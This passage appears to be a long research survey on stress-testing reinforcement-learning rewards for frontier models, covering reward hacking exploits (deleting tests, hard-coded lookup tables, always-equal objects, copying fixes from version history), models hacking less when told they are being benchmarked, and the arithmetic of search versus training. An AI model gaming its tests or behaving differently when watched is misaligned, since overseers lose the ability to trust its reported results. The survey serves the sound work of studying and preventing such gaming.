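# Stress-testing rewards for the most capable AI policies when no stronger model exists to test them

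## What is a reward stress test, and why would one want a stronger optimizer to run it?

A reward stress test is a search for ways to score highly on an AI training task without doing the task. Developers run it before training, or early on, so they can fix the scoring before a model learns to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The test is needed because this procedure doesn't check whether the behaviour that scored highly was the right one.

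*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually train a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. They take a real software project, restore it to its state just before someone fixed a bug, and give the agent the bug report. They also keep a set of hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent earns its reward if its finished code passes these tests. The method scales well because no human has to judge the result.

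The policy is the model in training, which turns situations (the bug report, the files read so far) into actions (the next edit or command). A rollout is one complete attempt. The reward is the score that training maximizes, but the word also refers to whatever produces that score: the tests, the program that runs them, and the machine the agent works on. The true objective is what the developers want, a correct repair, and passing the tests only approximates it.

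An exploit is a behaviour that earns high reward while failing the true objective. Gui lists familiar examples: the agent deletes or rewrites the tests, writes code that handles only the tested inputs, or makes the program quit early with the status code for success. It can also copy the official fix from the project's version history, if whoever built the environment left it there. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

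Reward hacking is a policy's use of exploits, and training can make a policy repeat an exploit it first found by chance. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on contest problems, using a test program with three deliberate holes. One hole let the model submit an object that Python treats as equal to everything, so any comparison with the right answer came out true. The pass rate on these leaky tests climbed to 0.86, and a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was going well. On a complete set of tests not used in training, the pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

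### The test as a search

Developers run a stress test to learn about that collapse ahead of time. The developer picks a tester, which can be a model, a person, a search procedure or a team of these, and lets it maximize the reward by any means it can find. Then somebody inspects the top-scoring behaviour. If the top score went to a deleted test file rather than a sound repair, the developer changes the scoring to restore the tests from a protected copy, and runs the tester again. The rerun is needed because closing one hole can lead the tester to exploit another. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the holes in their test program, the models in training shifted to the ones that still earned reward.

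*StoreBench* (2026), which presents a simulated commerce environment for AI agents, used a loop like this. It audited 756 trials and searched the code for exploits. It fixed each exploit it found, wrote a regression test that fails if the exploit ever works again, and added the exploit to a reference player that replays all of them. After the fixes, this player averaged a score of 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for honest trading strategies.

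Without such a loop, the policy ends up testing its own reward during training. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks, removed version history and leftover build folders from the environment only after early experiments showed its models copying fixes and finished code from them. For the language model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a dedicated attacking agent searched for exploits, and repairs continued until it found none in any environment.

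How much a stress test proves when it finds no exploits depends on how good the tester is at finding them. Either the reward has no exploit the policy could find, or it has one and the tester missed it. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the reward contains an exploit the policy would eventually find. If the tester would catch such an exploit nine times in ten, finding none lowers the chance from 50% to about 9%. If the tester would catch it one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 47%, and the developer learns almost nothing. *StoreBench* distinguishes "no current model exploits this" from "no optimizer can profit from this", and a stress test can only establish something like the first.

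*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows how easily a weak tester can mislead. In its text games, researchers can verify whether a model has hacked. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all hacked, though often only after several games of winning and losing. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never did in the same configuration. A developer who had used either of those two as the tester, or stopped after the first game, could have wrongly concluded that the games could not be hacked.

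The choice of tasks can mislead in the same way. Gui gave coding models 20 hard problems from large projects such as the Linux kernel, in a sealed environment that contained no leaked answers. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and these searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. A tester given only easy tasks may never resort to them.

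### Thresholds in capability

There was evidence before today's coding agents that stronger optimizers find exploits that weaker ones miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set up four simulated environments: motorway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these environments, each paired with a true objective that they could measure but did not train on. They then varied the policy's capability, mostly by changing the number of parameters in its neural network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As a check, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the policy's actions and the quality of its observations.

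In one traffic environment, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the policy controls some of the cars. The true objective includes a short average commute. The flawed reward used average speed instead, which seems similar. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little, but larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. The cars already on the motorway far outnumbered those waiting, so average speed rose, while the commute of anyone stuck on the slip road grew without limit.

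True performance fell with greater capability for five of the nine rewards. For four of those five it fell suddenly: past some network size the reward jumped, the true objective dropped, and the policy was doing something different in kind. Pan and colleagues called these shifts phase transitions and stressed how little warning came before them. For a stress test the consequence is awkward. A tester just below the threshold in the traffic example would have produced a polite merge, and the developer would have approved the reward. (Whether a series of weaker models could at least hint at a coming threshold is a separate question, about forecasting.)

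The other measures of capability mostly showed the same pattern. When the traffic policy could set its acceleration more finely, its reward stayed about level and the true objective fell. Longer training in Riverraid helped at first and then hurt. Comparing the reward with the true objective on ordinary behaviour would not have been enough to expose the flaws, because the two were positively correlated in most cases, whether or not hacking occurred.

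The experiment is limited because Pan and colleagues built the flaws in by hand and used networks that were tiny by present standards. The insulin case also stretches the idea of a true objective. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which counted as failure only because the researchers had stipulated a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. Four of the nine rewards did no harm as networks grew. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded survival without shooting, the bigger networks flew better and the game score, which served as the true objective, rose. Even there, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

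### Why not prove the reward safe?

If so much hangs on the tester, a proof that no policy could ever exploit the reward would be far better than a test. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a guarantee is possible. Take two reward functions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each (with later rewards discounted). The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

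J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no two such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable. For the coding agent, let J₁ be the test score and J₂ the quality of the repair. Suppose one policy writes honest repairs that fail a badly written test, and another writes lookup tables that pass every test. These two policies are enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, because switching from the first to the second raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

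Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, since no choice of rooms scores better on it while being worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. Leaving things out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but the harmless and hackable cases look much alike even with only three rooms.

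Their main theorem concerns sets of policies with "volume", meaning roughly that the set contains some policy along with every small variation on it. On any such set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function slopes in a single fixed direction across the space of those frequencies. If the two slopes differ even slightly in direction, some small change to the policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The theorem also applies to the set of policies that already score close to the maximum, because that set has volume too.

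The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, for which useful unhackable rewards always exist. But a training run makes small adjustments to a very large number of weights, which is very different from choosing from a short list. The policies that a network of fixed size can represent may form an infinite set without volume, a case that Skalse and colleagues only partly characterize. So the theorem does not show that every test suite must fail, but it does rule out a general guarantee for a reward that only approximates the true objective.

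Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition even counts pairs of policies that are no cause for concern, such as one involving a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes but solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the reward does worse on the true objective than the base policy, and a reward is hackable if its optimal policy does worse in this way. This definition is closer to what developers care about. Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a realistic coding task, so developers would want a tester stronger than the policy because the strongest available optimizer comes closest to the optimal one.

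### The policy with nothing above it

New models do not necessarily cheat more than earlier ones. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) did find a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. But Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible tests and on held-out ones, though a model that programs poorly can fail held-out tests without gaming anything. According to figures from the security company Gray Swan, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

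Such rates measure how often a model uses exploits, not whether it can find them. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of rollouts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line is very unlikely to have made the model less able. Beigi and colleagues saw something similar in training. Switching to the complete tests suppressed the hacking, but the models could still describe the exploits when asked, and the hacking came back quickly once the leaky reward returned. Because reinforcement learning rewards a policy for any exploit it finds, a low rate today is weak evidence about what further training on a flawed reward would produce.

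A developer training a small policy can avoid this problem by having a larger model attack the reward first. If the larger model finds nothing after a serious search, the small policy probably won't either. But a frontier policy is at least as capable as any other model its developer can use, so every available tester is at best its equal and may fall below a capability threshold like the one in the traffic simulation. The catalogue of known exploits is also of limited help, because it covers what earlier and mostly weaker models found, and the frontier policy is the model most likely to find new exploits.

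## What advantage does a tester need over the policy?

A tester can be "stronger" than the policy in several ways, and it can have some of these advantages without the others. It may think of exploits that the policy couldn't. It may make more attempts, or have information that the policy lacks, such as the grader's code, the hidden tests or the right answers. Its instructions may be to look for exploits, while the policy's are to do the task. It may also be better at recognizing exploits when they occur.

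A tester of a frontier policy lacks the first of these advantages by definition, because if the developer had an unreleased stronger model to test with, the policy would not be at the frontier. The tester can still have the other four, and their value depends on how much they raise the tester's chance of finding an exploit before the policy does.

### Advantages at equal ability

A tester's ability to think of an exploit matters most near a capability threshold like the one in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, because a tester below the threshold may not produce the exploit in any realistic number of attempts. A tester as capable as the policy largely avoids this problem. If the tester is a copy of the policy from before training, it can in principle produce any exploit that the policy can produce when training starts.

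Extra information can give a tester a large advantage. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, another set. On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were perhaps harder and the agent software was different, so the 43-fold difference can't be attributed to the visible scoring code alone.

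A developer can give the tester information that the policy never sees. Some of the exploits the tester then finds will depend on that information, so fixing them may guard against something the policy would never have done. The policy can still learn some of what is hidden, because every score reveals a little about the hidden tests. In one of METR's examples, o3 traced back through the running program to find the correct answer, which the grader had already computed.

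Instructing a tester to cheat overcomes its reluctance to do so. A tester that cheats only when honest work has stalled, as Gui's coding models mostly did, wastes most of its attempts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a prompt that says the training run is meant to test environments for weaknesses, then adds, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity".

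An experiment in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much information and instruction together help a tester when ability is equal. The researchers trained models on open-ended professional tasks, using model-written rubrics (weighted checklists of what an answer should contain or avoid). Before training on a task, a model acting as an adversary read the rubric and wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. On tasks whose rubrics the procedure later rewrote, the useless answer had scored an average of 0.43 higher than the honest one, on a scale where 1 is full marks. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics counted as hackable, though that includes any rubric under which the honest answer did not score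 at least 0.20 higher than the useless one.

In one version, a frozen copy of the model in training served as the adversary and filled every other supporting role. Training with the whole procedure still beat training on unrepaired rubrics by 10.3 points on a medical benchmark. The adversary probably accounts for only part of that gain. In a parallel version with an outside model in those roles, the total gain was 10.9 points, of which adding the adversary contributed 2.7. Rubrics written by a model are also easy to exploit. When nearly all of them are exploitable, a tester that is only as capable as the policy but can read the rubric doesn't need much of an advantage, though rare exploits are harder for it to find.

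Recognition differs from the rest because the policy doesn't need it. Training reinforces an exploit whether or not anybody has identified it, but a tester's discovery is useful only once somebody sees that the high score was undeserved. METR found that telling a brittle hack from a clever optimization often takes domain knowledge and careful reading of the code, and expects this to get harder as models improve. It also tried two ways of catching hacks on the same set of runs: checking for abnormally high scores and having another model read the transcripts. Both methods caught the same two cases, the model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. A tester that cheats on instruction has an advantage here, because the developer can ask it to explain what it did.

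### Finding the exploit first

All of this fits into one condition. Let p be the chance that a single attempt produces a particular exploit, and N the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

If an exploit has probability p of appearing in each attempt, Np is the expected number of times it appears in N attempts. When Np is 1, the chance of at least one appearance is 63%, and when it is 3, the chance is 95%. A tester finds the exploit first if its Np becomes large while the policy's is still small. Ability, information and instruction all raise the tester's p, and a longer search raises N. Poor recognition lowers the product, so a tester that recognizes half of the exploits it produces has in effect made half as many attempts.

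Training involves a great many attempts. The run behind *MiMo-V2.6* used batches of 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 rollouts per training step. Suppose a policy trained at this scale produces some exploit at a constant rate of once per million rollouts.

| Search | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, 1 step | 25,088 | 1 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
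| Policy, 28 steps | 702,464 | 1 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Policy, 100 steps | 2,508,800 | 1 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Tester with the same rate | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Tester with more attempts | 3,000,000 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Tester with a higher rate | 10,000 | 300 | 3 | 95% |

Ten thousand attempts is less than half of one training step, and only about six attempts per prompt when spread evenly over 1,568 prompts. To have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit, a tester that produces it at the same rate as the policy needs about 3 million attempts. With only 10,000 attempts, the tester needs a rate about 300 times the policy's.

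*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs, which are only an analogy for tests of rewards. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 independent prompts has a less than 5% chance of missing the problem. A behaviour ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same mismatch of scale, in which a model can look safe in a small trial and still give dangerous answers when it handles billions of requests.

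Kaur argues that it is better to make a test more discriminating than to make it larger. For example, a procedure might bring out the harmful behaviour nine times in ten if the model is unsafe and one time in ten if it is safe. If ordinary prompts trigger the behaviour once in a thousand times in the unsafe model and half as often in the safe one, then a single run of the procedure that doesn't bring out the behaviour is as strong a sign of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

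A factor of 300 may be achievable for some exploits, because the tester's advantages can multiply. If seeing the scoring code really gave the tester METR's factor of 43, being told to cheat would only have to contribute another factor of seven. This is a generous reading of METR's comparison, and it assumes that the policy can't see the scoring code.

It also matters which exploits become more frequent. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to make a small language model show a rare behaviour more often while preserving the behaviour's natural forms. Its 21 tasks involved simple behaviours, such as swearing or switching language, that occurred in between one in ten and one in 100,000 responses. A method had to raise the rate to at least 10%, a 10,000-fold increase for the rarest behaviours.

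Prompts and other methods that involved no training used little compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls, and their results still poorly matched what the model does unprompted. Fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up only after about a million calls, because the examples first had to turn up through ordinary sampling. A tester told to cheat may likewise cheat far more often and still hardly ever produce the particular exploit the policy will find. Xun and colleagues also had an easier job than a reward tester has, because they knew which behaviour they wanted and could confirm it with a simple text search.

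### From a first appearance to a habit

One lucky rollout doesn't turn a policy into a reward hacker. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied what has to happen next. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on maths problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accept nonsense as a correct answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For 14 patterns of this kind, Lyu and colleagues measured before training how often the policy produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates by the number of rollouts per step, 256, to get what they call exposure:

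exposure = N × p × (the judge's acceptance rate).

This is the expected number of rewarded appearances per step. The patterns naturally appeared far too rarely to have any effect, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to produce each one in a fixed share of its answers, between 0.3% and 4%.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in only 6 of those runs. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation took hold. In six further runs, the researchers paired patterns so that one had higher exposure and the other had either a higher frequency or a higher acceptance rate. The pattern with higher exposure took hold first in all six.

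These results support using a product like Np, but they also show that a pattern can first appear long before it takes over. In the main runs, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold, and no pattern took hold from a starting exposure below 1.92 per step. The exploit in the worked example has a much lower exposure, about 0.025 rewarded appearances per step even if the grader always accepts it. It might appear and then die out, which would leave a tester more time than the 92% figure implies.

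Relying on that extra time would be risky. Lyu and colleagues used one small policy, crude exploits and only 300 training steps. They saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so the training algorithm reinforces it much more strongly. Frontier training concentrates on hard problems, and a subtler exploit might spread between tasks more easily than a stray brace.

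Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give another reason for caution in *SimHack*. They recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Policies that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and some that had hardly hacked at all picked up the exploit and amplified it quickly. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Using more rollouts per prompt made onset earlier, as one would expect if N matters, but so did moving from easy problems to hard ones.

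Lyu and colleagues mostly asked which of several exploits wins within a run, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training recipes, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The starting rate seems to predict fairly well which exploit comes first, but it predicts the timing poorly.

### A policy that improves during training

The policy's rate changes during training, because training is meant to make the policy more capable. *MiMo-V2.6* improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on a coding benchmark over its training run, and its technical report warns that a policy may discover shortcuts that earlier screening missed.

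Suppose the policy at first produces an exploit once in ten million rollouts. With the batch size above, the chance of seeing the exploit within 100 steps is 22% if that rate stays constant and 89% if it doubles every 20 steps. A tester fixed at the start keeps the one-in-ten-million rate, so it needs about 30 million attempts for a 95% chance of finding the exploit.

The mix of exploits can also change during training. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues paired a frequent pattern with one that the judge accepted more readily. In three of these runs, the frequent pattern took hold first, but the other had replaced it by step 300. Once the first exploit appears in most answers, it no longer scores better than average, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can gain on it. Measurements on the starting policy correctly predicted the first exploit in these three runs, but they couldn't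 predict the one present at the end.

A developer can repeat the test with newer copies of the policy. Each repeat lets the tester match the policy again, but it then falls behind until the next one. This gap matters most if the policy finds a hack between tests, because models that start hacking tend to continue. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again in later games, even though its weights didn't change.

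### What attacks on language models suggest

Attacks on language models offer an analogy for how quickly a tester falls behind the policy. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which language models tried to break the safety training of other language models. They covered more than 600 pairings, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open models whose safety training the researchers had removed so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. Each attacker used up to four known methods of persuasion and trickery on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request, and succeeded if any try produced a harmful answer.

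As a measure of capability, Panfilov and colleagues took the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1, and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's logit minus the target's. For each target they then fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate:

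logit(success) = kδ + b.

The median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It predicts that an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests when it matches its target, and on about 7% when it scores 62% on the exam and its target scores 82%. For gaps below −3.5, the line predicts almost no success, and the measured rates were at most 20%.

Targets became only gradually harder to break as their scores approached the best attacker's, then much harder once they passed it. The researchers used the median line to forecast the success of human attackers, whom they assigned a fixed exam score of 89.8%. They forecast that human success will decline as models pass that score, to about 11% against a model that scores 95%.

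Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and the forecast leaves them out. Exam scores also don't account for the effect of training a weak model specifically to attack, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge.

The main problem with applying the analogy to tests of rewards is that a target model can resist an attack, and a more capable target is better at recognizing a trick and refusing. A test suite or grading script is fixed, so it doesn't become harder to fool as the policy improves. The skills differ too. Success in these attacks correlated most strongly with exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy, while exploiting a grading script mostly requires understanding code. The attackers could also see only the target's answers, whereas a reward tester can read the grader.

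Rewards that use a language model as judge are closer to the case that Panfilov and colleagues studied. Even there, a judge's general quality is an unreliable guide to whether policies will exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it fine-tuned to verify answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the original in only one.

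So the fall in attack success doesn't carry over directly. A tester of fixed ability will keep finding the same exploits in the same reward, however capable the policy becomes. How many of the policy's exploits the tester misses depends on the gap between the tester and the policy as it will be later in training. A team attacking a stronger model can watch its success rate drop, but a team testing rewards may not notice its tester falling behind, because the tester can perform as well as ever while the policy moves on to exploits that the tester can't produce.

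## Can more search make up for the lack of a stronger model?

A developer who has no stronger model can still give the available one more attempts at each task. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the same task, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. The model doesn't change, so all the pressure towards high reward comes from the selection. If the model sometimes produces an exploit that scores higher than honest work, best-of-n with a large enough n will select that exploit, and someone can then inspect it.

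KL divergence measures how far this selection moves behaviour away from the plain model. For each answer that best-of-n returns, divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the plain model, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, in nats. To calculate it, let u be the share of the plain model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n, so

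KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound otherwise. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to earlier work. Ties are common in coding, where the tests usually either pass or fail. If half of a model's answers pass, best-of-n can only pick one of the passing answers at random, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Honest repairs and exploits then share the top score, so a tester has to inspect all the passing answers, not just the one selected.

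Without ties, the divergence grows very slowly with n. The last column of the table uses the previous section's arithmetic for independent attempts.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence in nats | Rarest behaviour with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 334 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 1 in 334,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 20.0 | 1 in 440 million |

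Each extra nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. These sample counts are also for a single task. Drawing 60,000 samples for each of the 1,568 prompts in one *MiMo-V2.6* training batch would take 94 million rollouts, the same number used in 3,750 steps of that model's training.

### How far does training go?

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its base model than best-of-n sampling can. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents before and after training on multi-turn tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the log probability ratio between the trained and base models reached about 228 for the trained policy's successful rollouts. Best-of-n would need roughly 10⁹⁹ samples to diverge that much.

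That number greatly overstates how inaccessible the trained policy's behaviour is. The ratio covers every word of a long rollout, including the reasoning, and a rollout worded differently might do exactly the same thing. The trained policy also assigned the base model's own successful rollouts a log-probability about 26 nats higher than the base model did, so part of the 228 probably reflects greater confidence in ordinary steps.

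A tester only needs to see the exploit in some form. If a policy shows a behaviour with probability p, it must diverge by at least ln(1/p) nats to show that behaviour in every answer. For an exploit that appears once per million rollouts, this minimum is 13.8 nats. Three million samples give a 95% chance of seeing that exploit and correspond to a divergence of about 13.9 nats. A search can therefore find it even if training later changes the policy by hundreds of nats in other ways.

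### The same reward under search and training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic comparison of the two methods. The researchers studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

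An example from Gao and colleagues shows how quickly search can find a flaw in a reward model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. Out of 100, it scored a muddled description of a tornado highest, which the gold model scored at −0.34, against 0.48 for the sponge. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes. The gold model scored even this above the sponge, at 0.55, so it is evidently imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want.

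Averaged over many prompts, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, more reward brings less of the true objective, which is called overoptimization. A developer could try to restrain the policy by stopping training before this happens. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula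 can't hold very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n went further than reinforcement learning, both in improving the gold score and in damaging it afterwards. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning builds on the changes made by earlier steps, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward. A policy's style can change a lot without affecting either score, while a tiny, targeted change can alter what the policy does. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

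Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared at equal reward instead. Reinforcement learning at first showed a larger gap between reward and gold score, but later peaked at a higher gold score. A developer using best-of-n to stand in for training should therefore aim for the reward that the trained policy is likely to reach, regardless of divergence. Even then, similar average scores don't guarantee that both methods found the same exploits.

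Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between reward and gold score was nearly the same. If this held generally, a weaker tester would be less of a handicap than Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation suggests. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, on single answers to written prompts, with models they considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their formulas may fail for more capable models.

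Later work found the same rise and fall under different training methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true objective. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a curve shaped like the best-of-n formula fitted about equally well, so there is little reason to rely on the exact form. Size did matter here, but in the opposite direction from Pan and colleagues' result. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, and the largest was less prone to it.

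### An exchange rate from a board game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a policy needs to match a better-trained one in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible moves. On a 9×9 board, Jones then varied how many positions the networks could examine before each move, from 1 to 512.

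Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search, until the search covered only a single position. A network with a tenth of the training therefore needs about 15 times as much search to play equally well, and one with a hundredth needs about 225 times as much. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve only one decision at a time, while training has to improve the network's play everywhere.

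This seems to favour the tester, who can concentrate on a few environments while the policy learns from thousands. If a flaw lies in a grading script that many tasks share, the tester only needs to find it once. Another result from Hex also seems to favour the tester. A player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if the player with twice the compute drew twice as many random numbers and the highest number won. If skill worked like that, more attempts could completely replace a better model. Jones treats the matching win rates as a possible coincidence.

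But a Hex player on this board never has more than 81 legal moves, so a search can consider all of them, while a coding agent can write almost anything. Each network's gains from search also levelled off. The exchange rate applies where extra search still helps, and nobody has shown that a similar rate holds for exploits in coding environments.

### Does training add anything that sampling would miss?

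Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning makes new behaviour possible in language models or only makes existing behaviour more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by comparing trained models with the base models they started from. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models did better with one try, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 tries.

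The researchers saw the same pattern in code and in visual reasoning. As one training run progressed, the success rate with a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. Correct answers in mathematics could be lucky guesses, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In one set of school-level problems, the base model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. The base model also assigned a high probability to a trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

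Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. A later result fits their view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them within 64 tries.

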